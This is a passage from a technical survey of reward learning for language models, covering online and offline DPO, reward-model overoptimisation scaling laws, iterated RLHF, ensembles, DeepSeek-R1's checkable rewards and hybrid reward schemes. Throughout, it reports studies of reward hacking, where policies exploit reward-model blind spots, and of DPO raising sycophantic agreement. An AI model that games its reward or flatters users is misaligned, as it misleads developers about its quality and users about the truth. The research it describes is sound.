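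*Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on a family of open models, shows the same pattern on instructions that a program can check, such as a required format. Offline DPO left the 8-billion-parameter model's score on the IFEval benchmark at about 80. Online DPO, with a judge scoring the model's own answers, raised it to 86.1, slightly above the 85.8 from reinforcement learning on the programmatic checks. Reinforcement learning followed by online DPO reached 89.6. The judge did not check the constraints explicitly; it scored how well each answer served the request. (If the judge was prompted rather than trained for the task, this is borderline evidence for reward learning, but the benefit of fresh answers is clear either way.)

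Offline DPO sometimes beats training on a reward directly. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) compared the two methods on models from the Qwen and Gemma families. It measured how often each trained model beat its family's original model, excluding ties. Training on the reward did better in three of four settings, by as much as 72% to 47%. In the fourth, where a Qwen model had first learned from demonstrations, DPO won 82% of the time and training on the reward won 74%. A developer with a strong set of demonstrations and suitable comparisons may gain nothing from training on a reward, which is the more complex method.

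### What open model developers use

Published training reports from late 2025 and 2026 include all of these methods. Developers who want a better conversational model usually keep a trained reward model. Mistral's *Ministral 3* (2026) uses online DPO. The policy writes two answers to each prompt, and a reward model estimates the probability that each is the better one. DPO then weights the answers by these probabilities instead of treating one as the winner. Mistral found this significantly better than imitation and offline DPO at matching human preferences. Online DPO also helped to stop answers that never end, because the system automatically counts an endless answer as the loser. Mistral applies the same stage to its reasoning models after reinforcement learning, to improve their conversation.

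Nvidia trains its Nemotron 3 models partly by reinforcement learning on a reward model. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), this stage follows training on checkable rewards and software engineering, and is meant to improve instruction following, robustness and overall interaction quality. For the smaller *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia built a generative reward model by training a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model with reinforcement learning. The report cites several studies in which generative reward models generalise better than scalar ones and so reduce the risk of reward hacking. A reward model of that size takes far more resources to build than InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter one, although a developer can use it to train more than one policy.

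Offline DPO is still used where developers can construct good pairs easily. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on fully open models, uses it to improve reasoning beyond what imitation alone can achieve. Its developers rely on delta learning, which assumes that the gap in quality between two answers matters more than the quality of either. For many pairs, a strong model writes the chosen answer and a much weaker one writes the rejected answer, so nobody has to judge them. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) reuses the Olmo pairs for a mixture-of-experts model, which activates only part of its network for each token. DPO left that model less accurate than imitation had, until the developers switched off the mechanisms that spread work evenly across the network's parts.

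Pairs made this way can teach unwanted habits. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) examined the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. Its DPO data combined 125,000 pairs from delta learning, 125,000 that a GPT model had judged, and 10,000 from longer conversations. The model's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled during DPO, and later training on checkable rewards did not remove the habit. Training on the judged pairs alone produced less sycophancy than training on the delta-learning pairs alone.

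Some developers who choose offline DPO still use a reward model to prepare the data. For AMALIA, a model for European Portuguese, the developers sampled 32 answers per prompt from their own model, scored them with an existing reward model, and kept the best and worst as a pair. *AMALIA Technical Report* (2026) says this worked better than taking answers from other models. But some scores declined, and the developers suspect the reward model favoured answers that did not strictly follow the task's constraints.

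Amazon's open training recipe, *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), gives the most detailed account of what a single off-the-shelf reward model can achieve. The researchers trained a 106-billion-parameter model in eight stages, the last of which was reinforcement learning with a publicly available 8-billion-parameter reward model. They chose this over DPO because the reward model scores the policy's own answers, and they put it last to limit the time for reward hacking. The stage raised the win rate on Arena-Hard's difficult prompts from 83% to 89%, and on creative writing from 39% to 53%. The other benchmarks they monitored during the stage moved by at most 1.3 points.

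The reward model worked poorly on some kinds of prompts. When Chang and colleagues trained on a more varied and complex set, the reward rose slowly, and scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. They also excluded prompts with complicated constraints and agent tasks because the model could not score them reliably. They settled on 75,815 prompts from a dataset of mostly short conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, and used other rewards for reasoning, code and agents. The reward model was therefore efficient and effective for conversation, but it could not provide the reward for a general-purpose system.

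## How far a learned reward can be optimised before quality falls

Amazon's developers put their reward-model stage last to limit the time for reward hacking. It is expensive to measure with human raters how long a policy can safely train on a fixed reward model, because each measurement needs many new judgments. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this expense in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by replacing the human raters with a model.

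### A reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues treated the scores of InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true quality of an answer. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as better. They then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels. The researchers optimised answers for a proxy's scores and used the gold scores to check whether the answers were really improving.

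They optimised in two ways, using reinforcement learning with PPO and best-of-n selection. In best-of-n selection, the policy generates n answers to a prompt and the system returns the one with the highest proxy score, leaving the policy unchanged. A larger n means stronger optimisation. The KL divergence of the selected answers' distribution from the original policy is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 for 10 answers, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000.

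One prompt asked what is full of holes but still holds water. With ten answers to choose from, selection returned "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With a hundred, it returned a sentence about a tornado stirring up sharp debris. The proxy score rose to 0.90 and the gold score fell to −0.34, below the original policy's average of zero. Single prompts are erratic, and with 30,000 answers the gold score for this one recovered to 0.55. Averaged over many prompts, though, the gold scores followed smooth curves. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues fitted

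best-of-n: gain = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (a − b × ln d)

The gain is the rise in the gold score, and a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. The a term represents the early improvement, and the b term represents the errors that eventually outweigh it. If a were 1 and b were 0.2, for example, the gain from best-of-n would peak at 1.25, when d = a/(2b) = 2.5, or about 1,400 answers, and then fall. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence for the same improvement, but its gold score peaked higher.

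Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, according to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which measured quality by win rates judged by GPT-4. Overoptimisation therefore still occurs without a separate reward model, a possibility that Rafailov and colleagues had left open when they introduced DPO.

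### What moves the peak

Larger reward models tolerated more optimisation. The coefficient b fell smoothly as the number of parameters grew, following a roughly logarithmic trend. For reinforcement learning, a hardly changed.

More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training for four passes over the same 2,000 comparisons gave no improvement over one pass, while one pass over 8,000 comparisons was substantially better.

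The size of the policy mattered less than Gao and colleagues had expected. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with better answers than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. This suggests that a developer need not enlarge the reward model every time the policy grows, which would help keep reward learning competitive. However, the experiment covered only two sizes, and neither policy could deliberately manipulate its reward model. Gao and colleagues warn that their laws may not hold for policies that can do so.

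At any given KL divergence, policies trained with a KL penalty had the same gold score as those trained without it, so the penalty acted like early stopping. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

The main limitation of the design is that a synthetic judge supplies the labels, so the experiment measures the mismatch between the proxy and the labels, but not between the labels and what people want. Human raters sometimes prefer an answer that only looks right, and a policy can exploit that mistake even if the reward model predicts the raters perfectly. With human labels, this exploitation would add to the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues measured.

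### When an imperfect score does no harm

A reward model can be wrong without causing quality to fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the example of a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. The constant makes every score wrong but does not change the ranking, so best-of-n selection still returns the best of the n answers.

Random errors need not cause a decline either. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, and that quality and noise are normally distributed with equal variance. Gao and colleagues show that half of any rise in the proxy score is then real improvement, so quality never falls as the score rises. For quality to fall, the errors must get worse among the answers that optimisation favours. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training comparisons, the reward model may learn to reward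 length and keep doing so at lengths where it no longer helps.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proves that under best-of-n and some similar methods, average true quality can change direction at most once as optimisation gets stronger. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. If it rises and then falls, a developer can look for the peak using a sample of answers that have both proxy and trusted scores, and stop optimising there. This prevents the decline, but further improvement requires a better reward model.

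### How much a set of comparisons can buy

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of data. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, September 2026) gives one. The best achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of min(ln M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed from the starting policy.

They derive it by treating training as a problem of selection. Imagine a list of every possible response. Each has a true reward, drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Any given prompt makes each response suitable with probability p. Raters have compared M pairs from the list before the prompt arrives. The starting policy chooses among suitable responses without knowing anything about their rewards, so on average it earns the mean. The trained policy can use the comparisons,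 but can move no further than K from the starting policy. Its average gain over the mean then satisfies

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

The proof establishes two limits, and the smaller one applies. The limit from K holds however much the policy knows about the rewards. A general inequality restricts how far the average of any quantity can rise when a probability distribution moves by a KL divergence of K. For normally distributed rewards, the inequality gives

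gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

for every positive number t. The tightest version has t = √(2K)/σ, which makes the two terms equal and their sum σ√(2K).

The limit from M depends on how many responses raters have compared. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and on average at most 2pM of those suit the prompt. Because rewards are independent, the comparisons give no information about any other response, so its expected reward is the mean. The policy can therefore do no better than choose the best suitable response that raters have compared, or an average response if that is better. The highest of N draws from a normal distribution is on average at most σ√(2 ln N) above the mean, and here N is 1 + 2pM, where the one counts the average response.

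The bound holds for any use of the comparisons, with or without a reward model, and whether the labels are noisy or error-free. Aouad and colleagues also show how to get close to it. Raters compare every pair within a set of about √(2M) responses, which uses all M comparisons and, if the labels are error-free, ranks the whole set. For large K and M, the resulting gain is at least about 71% of the bound.

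If 1% of responses suit a given prompt, so that p is 0.01, and K is large enough not to matter, the ceilings are:

| Comparisons (M) | 1 + 2pM | Ceiling on the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 61 | 2.9σ |
| 30,000 | 601 | 3.6σ |
| 300,000 | 6,001 | 4.2σ |
| 3,000,000 | 60,001 | 4.7σ |

Increasing the number of comparisons from 300,000 to 3 million adds only about 0.5σ. The gain depends on the square root of a logarithm, so doubling the ceiling requires raising 1 + 2pM to the fourth power. Starting from 300,000 comparisons, that would take about 65 million billion comparisons.

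The formula also indicates how far to optimise. With 300,000 comparisons, K stops being the limiting factor at a KL divergence of about 8.7, equivalent to choosing the best of roughly 16,000 answers. Aouad and colleagues advise developers to increase K in line with ln(pM), because a smaller K leaves information in the comparisons unused and a larger one risks overoptimisation.

They tested the law with newer models in a version of Gao and colleagues' design. The gold model was a Nemotron reward model with 70 billion parameters, and the proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. A fixed policy wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave 300,000 pairs. For each setting, they used ten proxies trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They recorded the highest average gold score each proxy achieved on 128 new prompts when selecting from up to 8,192 answers.

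For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak scores, compared with 80.3% for a curve based on √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. Across all three proxy sizes, the √(ln M) curve explained between 97.0% and 99.2% of the variation. It still explained about 95% to 96% when random noise reversed about a third of the labels.

The evidence for slow growth is therefore strong, but the exact formula is less certain. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on ln M fitted almost as well, and slightly better with noisy labels. Each curve also had two adjustable constants, so the test shows how the gain grows with data but not whether the ceiling is at 4.2σ. Instead of training a policy on the rewards, the researchers used best-of-n and a second method that reweights existing answers to approximate the ideal result of reinforcement learning.

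### How binding the ceiling is

A small amount of data achieves most of the gain, so even huge increases in labelling add little. In the example, 3,000 comparisons allow 69% of the gain that 300,000 do, and a developer with a tenth of a rival's labels gives up only about half a standard deviation. Among competing methods, training on a checkable reward benefits most from the law, because a program can score every new answer, which removes the limit from M and leaves only the limit from K. On open-ended tasks, where no such program exists, competing methods that rely on comparisons face the same limit from M as reward learning.

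The assumption of independent rewards also makes the numerical ceiling unreliable. In the selection model, comparing two responses gives no information about a third. Real reward models are useful because they generalise, so a comparison of two essays affects the scores of many similar ones. The probability p represents this only crudely, as the overlap between the answers that suit different prompts. The proxies in the experiment were real reward models that could generalise, yet their gains also grew very slowly. For labels collected in advance, generalisation seems to change the height of the ceiling more than how fast it rises.

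A developer who keeps collecting labels during training departs from the law's assumptions in a more important way. Aouad and colleagues assume that raters compare responses before optimisation begins, and they measure the gain from a fixed starting policy. After a first round of training, raters could instead compare the improved policy's answers, which would show how to improve it further. Gao and colleagues used their own formula to estimate that if a developer covers the same total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the gain rises by b × d × ln k. Four rounds add about 1.4 × b × d, and sixteen add twice that. They assumed that a and b stay the same in every round, and expected the formula to fail once the rounds became too short.

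Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy, 70-million-parameter reward models and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In the first round, the gold score became negative once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth, it stayed positive at high divergence. Improvement slowed after about three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained after four.

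The best approach was to train each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far and restart the policy from its original state. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from earlier overoptimisation. The benefit therefore came mainly from a more accurate reward model rather than a better starting policy. The drawbacks are that the reward model's training set grows with every round and the developer discards the previous policy's training.

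Retraining the reward model can also reinforce its errors. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) study reward models that are retrained on the policy's answers. If the policy exploits a blind spot in the reward model, many of the new training examples will reflect that blind spot, and training on them can make it worse. In small simulations, this was most likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true preferences. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn that policies and evaluators often converge on shared blind spots as they adapt to each other.

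As a remedy, Gauthier and colleagues propose marking down an answer if its lead over a reference answer shrank when the reward model was last updated, since this suggests that the earlier version overrated it. When they compared this correction with standard retraining on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, nearly half of the comparisons were ties, and the correction won 55% of the rest. A version that used the judge's true preferences to calculate the correction won 63%. The practical version is therefore a modest improvement, so far shown only at a small scale.

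### Larger reward models and ensembles

More recent experiments support Gao and colleagues' finding that larger reward models are more robust. Wolf and colleagues got consistently higher gold scores with reward models of 160 million parameters than with 70 million. But scale alone does not solve the problem. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that larger models and better rewards each reduced reward hacking in models that process both images and text. The lowest rate, for a 32-billion-parameter model with an improved reward, was still 11.9%.

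Another remedy is an ensemble, in which several reward models score each answer. Disagreement between them suggests that the answer is unlike their training data, so a cautious developer can reduce its reward. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a formula for the size of the reduction:

cautious reward = −β × ln(average of e^(−r/β))

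Here r is the score from each model and β is the strength of the KL penalty. Suppose two models score an answer 3 and 1. With β at 10, the cautious reward is 1.95, close to their average. With β at 0.1, it is 1.07, close to the lower score. If both models score the answer 2, the cautious reward is 2 at any β. A developer who uses a weaker penalty, which lets the policy move further, should therefore be more cautious about disagreement between the models.

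In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, averaging the 70-million-parameter reward models from successive rounds was not significantly better than using the latest one. With 160-million-parameter models, averaging them or taking their lowest score came close to training on all the comparisons together. An ensemble cannot detect a mistake that all its members share, so it cannot fully replace new labels.

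Ensembles may be more useful for deciding what to label. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, compared four ways of collecting labels for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model at Google DeepMind:

- Offline training collects all comparisons on the starting policy's answers.
- Periodic training repeats the process after every 25,600 comparisons, using answers from the latest policy.
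- Online training updates the reward model and the policy after every 64 comparisons.
- Information-directed exploration is online training that also chooses which answers to compare. The policy writes 16 answers to each prompt, and an ensemble of 100 small networks attached to the reward model predicts the judge's choice for every pair. The judge then compares the pair on which the predictions vary most.

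Information-directed exploration with fewer than 20,000 comparisons matched offline training with 200,000. Earlier online methods had deteriorated sharply after a certain amount of training, and adding a small positive number to every training signal prevented this. Online training without a reward model did somewhat better than offline training but was not competitive with the version that had one.

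Asghari and colleagues extrapolate that a million comparisons chosen this way would match a billion collected offline. In Aouad and colleagues' formula, again with p at 0.01, going from a million comparisons to a billion raises the ceiling from 4.5σ to 5.8σ. If the extrapolation holds, collecting labels during training could take a policy well past the ceiling for the same number of labels collected in advance.

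This is the best evidence against the pessimistic reading, but it also depends on a synthetic judge. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback both supplied the labels and graded the results. The experiment shows that a policy can learn a judge's preferences from far fewer comparisons, but it does not show that the policy avoids exploiting the judge's mistakes. With human raters, the method would also need people to keep judging comparisons throughout training, as they did in the Atari experiments.

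## DeepSeek-R1: checkable answers in place of a learned reward

A policy trained against a reward model for long enough starts to exploit the model's errors. For questions with known answers, a developer can instead have a program check whether the policy is right, and train for much longer. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this on a large scale with two reasoning models, R1-Zero and R1, released in January 2025. It used no learned reward for R1-Zero, and used learned rewards only briefly for R1, to improve helpfulness and safety.

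### Training R1-Zero on right answers

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters. They went straight to reinforcement learning, without first training the model to imitate worked solutions, because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what it could discover. A program gave each response two rewards of equal weight:

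- The accuracy reward depended only on the final result, which was a boxed answer in mathematics and code that had to pass a set of test cases in programming.
- The format reward went to responses that enclosed their reasoning in a pair of tags, separate from the answer.

Neither reward depended on how good the reasoning was.

The training algorithm was GRPO. It converts the rewards for a group of answers to the same question into advantages, which set the direction and size of each update:

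advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the policy answers a question four times and is right once. If only accuracy counts, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives the right answer an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer −0.58, so training makes the right answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely. R1-Zero answered each question 16 times. A single right answer among 16 has an advantage of 3.87, so a rare success has a large effect. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question.

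PPO would also have needed a value function to predict the final reward, which is difficult when the model may later retract what it has written. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. DeepSeek also kept the KL penalty very small and replaced the reference policy with the latest one every 400 steps, so R1-Zero could move far from its starting point. With a learned reward, allowing it to move that far would have risked overoptimisation.

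R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. Its final score was well above the average competitor's. When it answered each problem 16 times and submitted its most common answer, it reached 86.7%. Its responses grew much longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent as it learned to check its own work. The run took 101,000 GPU-hours, or about $202,000 at rental prices.

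Some of the AIME 2024 problems could have been in the pretraining data, which runs to July 2024. DeepSeek filtered out text that matched its test questions but concedes that paraphrases could have remained. R1-Zero also scored 88.1% on China's 2024 national mathematics olympiad, which is a better test because it took place after the data ends.

### DeepSeek's two reasons

Guo and colleagues give two reasons for not using a neural reward model on reasoning tasks. They had seen policies hack such models during large-scale reinforcement learning, and retraining the reward model takes a lot of computation and complicates the process. These reasons are connected, since a developer has to retrain the model mainly because the policy has found a flaw in it, as in the Atari experiments.

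R1-Zero's training shows how much computation a learned reward model could have added. At 512 answers per step, the policy wrote about 5.3 million answers, each up to tens of thousands of tokens long. DeepSeek later built a helpfulness reward model for R1 with the same architecture as R1. Using a similar one to train R1-Zero would have meant running every answer through a second very large model. The checking programs needed no GPU memory, and DeepSeek ran them while the GPUs did other work.

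Checkable rewards suit a narrower range of tasks than a learned reward. DeepSeek's reasoning data included about 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming problems, 22,000 science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. The science questions were all multiple-choice so that a program could mark them. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine. It later trained a model to grade proofs.

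### Where R1 still needed learned rewards

R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English, and the model did poorly at writing and open-ended questions. DeepSeek therefore built R1 from the same pretrained model in four stages. The model first imitated several thousand readable solutions. It then trained on checkable rewards, with a small extra reward for keeping to one language. Next it imitated about 800,000 examples, a quarter of them unrelated to reasoning. Finally, it went through reinforcement learning on both checkable and learned rewards.

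DeepSeek trained two reward models for that last stage. The helpfulness model learned from 66,000 pairs of responses judged by DeepSeek-V3, an earlier chat model. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times, with the responses in random order, and DeepSeek kept only the pairs with a clear winner. The preferred and rejected responses were similar in length overall, so that the reward model would not simply learn to favour long ones. The safety model learned from responses to 106,000 prompts, with each response labelled safe or unsafe under written guidelines.

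The final stage lasted 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the last 400 because, it says, more steps could lead to reward hacking. Supplement B.5 of the paper documents this problem. During training on the helpfulness reward model, the reward kept rising while the policy's performance on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, declined.

Guo and colleagues attribute the decline to biases in the reward model that the policy learned to exploit. The evidence is indirect, because the reward model judged helpfulness on non-reasoning prompts, not contest programming. The policy could have become more helpful and still lost programming skill, much as the Llama model lost mathematical skill when Lanchantin and colleagues trained it only on user requests. If people had rated the answers lower as the reward rose, that would be clear evidence of hacking. Whatever the cause,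 the decline gave DeepSeek a good reason to keep the stage short.

Scores after each stage suggest what the learned rewards contributed:

| Model | Training just completed | AIME 2024 | Codeforces rating | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Checkable rewards only | 77.9 | 1,444 | 24.7 | 53.6 |
| R1, stage 1 | Imitation of readable solutions | 59.0 | 1,534 | 50.1 | 77.0 |
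| R1, stage 2 | Checkable rewards | 74.0 | 1,687 | 55.8 | 73.2 |
| R1, stage 3 | Imitation of 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 1,746 | 62.1 | 75.6 |
| R1, final | Checkable and learned rewards | 79.8 | 2,029 | 87.6 | 92.3 |

Stage 2 raised the AIME score by 15 points but had little effect on the two tests of user requests, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. The final stage raised those scores by about 25 and 17 points, and also raised the Codeforces rating. It included 1,300 steps without preference rewards, so the reward models may not account for all of the gain. Still, stage 2 had shown that checkable rewards alone do little for conversation.

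Reward learning was a short final stage of R1's training, as it was in Amazon's Rufus-Air. Guo and colleagues saw reliable rewards for tasks such as writing as an unsolved problem, and DeepSeek later went back to using models to grade tasks that a program cannot check.

### The two rewards under equal conditions

DeepSeek's choice does not show how much worse a learned reward would have done on the same training budget. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran that comparison on a small scale in *Where and What to Reward*. Each run trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained 4-billion-parameter model, on 5,000 prompts with the same PPO settings. Some runs used competition mathematics problems and others used ordinary chat requests. The reward came either from a program that checked the final answer or from a publicly available 8-billion-parameter reward model that was not given the correct answers.

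| Prompts and reward | MATH500 | AIME 2024–2026 | HumanEval (code) | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, answer checker | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Half mathematics, half chat, reward model | 78.6 | 12.9 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

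Training on chat requests with the reward model did nearly as well on MATH500 as training with the checker, although only 4.4% of the chat requests concerned mathematics. It did worse on the harder AIME problems and much better on AlpacaEval 2. The reward model had much less effect on conversation when the prompts were mathematics problems, because answers to these differ in little besides correctness.

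The AIME gap between the checker run and the chat run is uncertain. When Yin and colleagues repeated one of their runs with a different random seed, its AIME score changed by 1.5 points, more than half the gap. With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the chat run scored higher instead, at 15.7 against 13.5 for the checker run.

An AI judge produced the conversation scores, and it could share biases with the reward model. A second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave much lower scores but ranked the two runs in the same order, with 21.9 for the chat run and 8.9 for the checker run on AlpacaEval 2. The chat run also wrote longer answers, but it still led on Arena-Hard, 77.0 to 62.8, after a correction for length and formatting. No human raters took part, so the evidence that people would prefer the chat run's answers is indirect.

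Scale is a more serious limitation. Each run produced 60 rounds of 1,024 answers, a little over 1% as many as R1-Zero produced. Answers were limited to 3,072 tokens, compared with 65,536 for R1-Zero by the end of its training. The experiment therefore covers the early gains from reinforcement learning, not the long optimisation in which DeepSeek reports that policies hack reward models. The best of the 4-billion-parameter models scored 83.2 on MATH500, while R1-Zero scored 95.9.

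That best score came from a run that used the checker first and the reward model second, the same order as R1. This run also scored 14.7 on AIME and 80.3 on Arena-Hard, although it had twice as much training as the other runs. A developer who can use both rewards seems to have little reason to use only one.

### Gains from random rewards

Near-equal scores in mathematics are weak evidence for either reward if the model would have improved with almost any reward. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports such a case. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and random rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when correct answers were rewarded. Rewarding only answers that matched a wrong solution raised the score by 24.1 points.

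Shao and colleagues trace the effect of random rewards to clipping, which limits how far one round of updates can move the policy. GRPO and PPO compute the ratio of each token's current probability to its probability when the policy generated the answer. If the limit is 20%, clipping cancels updates that would raise the ratio further once it passes 1.2, and updates that would lower it further once it falls below 0.8. It still allows updates in the opposite direction. Random rewards push probabilities up and down equally often, so once a token's probability has passed either limit, the remaining updates on average move it back towards its old value.

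Clipping can pull a common token's probability back up after a fall, but not down after a rise. A token with an old probability above 0.83 can never reach a ratio of 1.2, because its probability cannot exceed 1. Over many updates, this strengthens whatever the model already tends to write.

One such habit of Qwen2.5-Math-7B is to reason by writing Python code, which it cannot run. Before training, 60.9% of its answers with code were right, compared with 28.0% of those without. Training on random or wrong rewards raised the share of answers with code from 65% to about 90% or more, so random rewards could improve the score without providing any information about mathematics.

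Other researchers dispute this explanation. *Checking the Checkers*, a survey by Gupta and Joshi (2026), describes a rival explanation, that the model had seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models, Shao and colleagues found that correct rewards had a clear advantage, while the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points. Another proposal is that strong models benefit in general and the clipping effect is too small to matter.

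Shao and colleagues found that random rewards rarely helped Llama or OLMo models, but a later experiment shows that they can. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), researchers trained a version of OLMo-2 on prompts made up of a mathematics instruction followed by random tokens, and assigned rewards by coin toss. Accuracy on held-out problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. The effect therefore depends on the training set-up as well as the model family.

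Yin and colleagues used the newer Qwen3 models, but they also used clipping at 20%, and their main comparison has no run with random rewards. Some of the improvement seen with both the checker and the reward model may therefore come from reinforcement learning bringing out abilities the Qwen3 models already had. Consistent with this, a training run on only 1,000 chat prompts raised the MATH500 score from 71.6 to 76.4, more than half of the full gain.

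Their replication on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct supports the conversation result much better than the mathematics result. MATH500 rose from 43.6 to 46.8 with the checker and to 47.2 with chat requests and the reward model. AIME went from 2.8 to 3.5 with the checker and to 2.5 with the reward model. The two rewards again did about equally well in mathematics, but the gains were too small to show much difference between them. In conversation, the checker raised AlpacaEval 2 from 20.8 to only 23.3, while the reward model raised it to 35.1. Arena-Hard scores were 27.2 with the checker and 45.9 with the reward model.

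A developer who wants a better conversational model therefore has good reason to use a reward model. In mathematics, the experiments suggest that a reward model can bring out ability a model already has about as well as a checker can. No one has yet tested whether training with a reward model could improve a model as much as R1-Zero improved.

### Combining a checker with a reward model

Checkers tend to err by rejecting correct answers that have an unexpected form, while reward models tend to err by accepting wrong answers that look right. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) measured both errors on 750 answers to mathematics problems that are hard to check automatically. The best rule-based checker accepted none of the wrong answers but only 68.4% of the correct ones. A 7-billion-parameter reward model for mathematics, with a low threshold for acceptance, accepted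 91.7% of the correct answers but also 46.4% of the wrong ones.

Their method, HERO, uses the checker to separate accepted answers from rejected ones and the reward model to rank the answers within each set. With the range set to 0.05, rejected answers receive rewards between −0.05 and 0.05 and accepted answers between 0.95 and 1.05, so a rejected answer can never score higher than an accepted one. When the checker rejects a whole group, the answers still receive different rewards, so the policy can learn from a question that would teach it nothing under plain GRPO. HERO also gives more weight to questions on which the reward model's scores vary most.

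Tao and colleagues compared HERO with each reward alone on Qwen3-4B-Base and on OctoThinker-8B, a weaker model from outside the Qwen family. Both models first learned from worked examples, and then trained on 2,000 problems that were either easy or hard for a program to check. The table gives average accuracy on easy-to-check and hard-to-check tests:

| Training problems | Reward | Qwen, easy tests | Qwen, hard tests | OctoThinker, easy tests | OctoThinker, hard tests |
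|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | Reward model | 56.4 | 54.6 | 38.1 | 28.7 |
| Easy to check | Checker | 58.3 | 57.1 | 37.6 | 30.3 |
| Easy to check | HERO | 62.0 | 66.3 | 40.1 | 32.6 |
| Hard to check | Reward model | 55.1 | 53.7 | 35.4 | 30.9 |
| Hard to check | Checker | 47.4 | 54.2 | 34.6 | 27.8 |
| Hard to check | HERO | 56.8 | 56.5 | 41.0 | 34.6 |

HERO had the highest average in every column for both kinds of training problem. After training on easy-to-check problems, the Qwen model scored 9.2 points higher on the hard-to-check tests with HERO than with the checker, while OctoThinker scored only 2.3 points higher. A GPT model graded the hard-to-check answers against reference solutions, so those scores also depend on an AI judge.

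The checker alone did badly when the training problems were hard to check. The Qwen model trained with it scored 47.4 on the easy tests, slightly below its 48.2 before reinforcement learning, while training with the reward model raised the score to 55.1. A learned reward can therefore be the better choice even in mathematics, if a program cannot recognise many of the correct answers. DeepSeek's reasons for avoiding a learned reward also do not rule out combining one with a checker, as this experiment did, because the checker limits how much a policy can gain from fooling the reward model.

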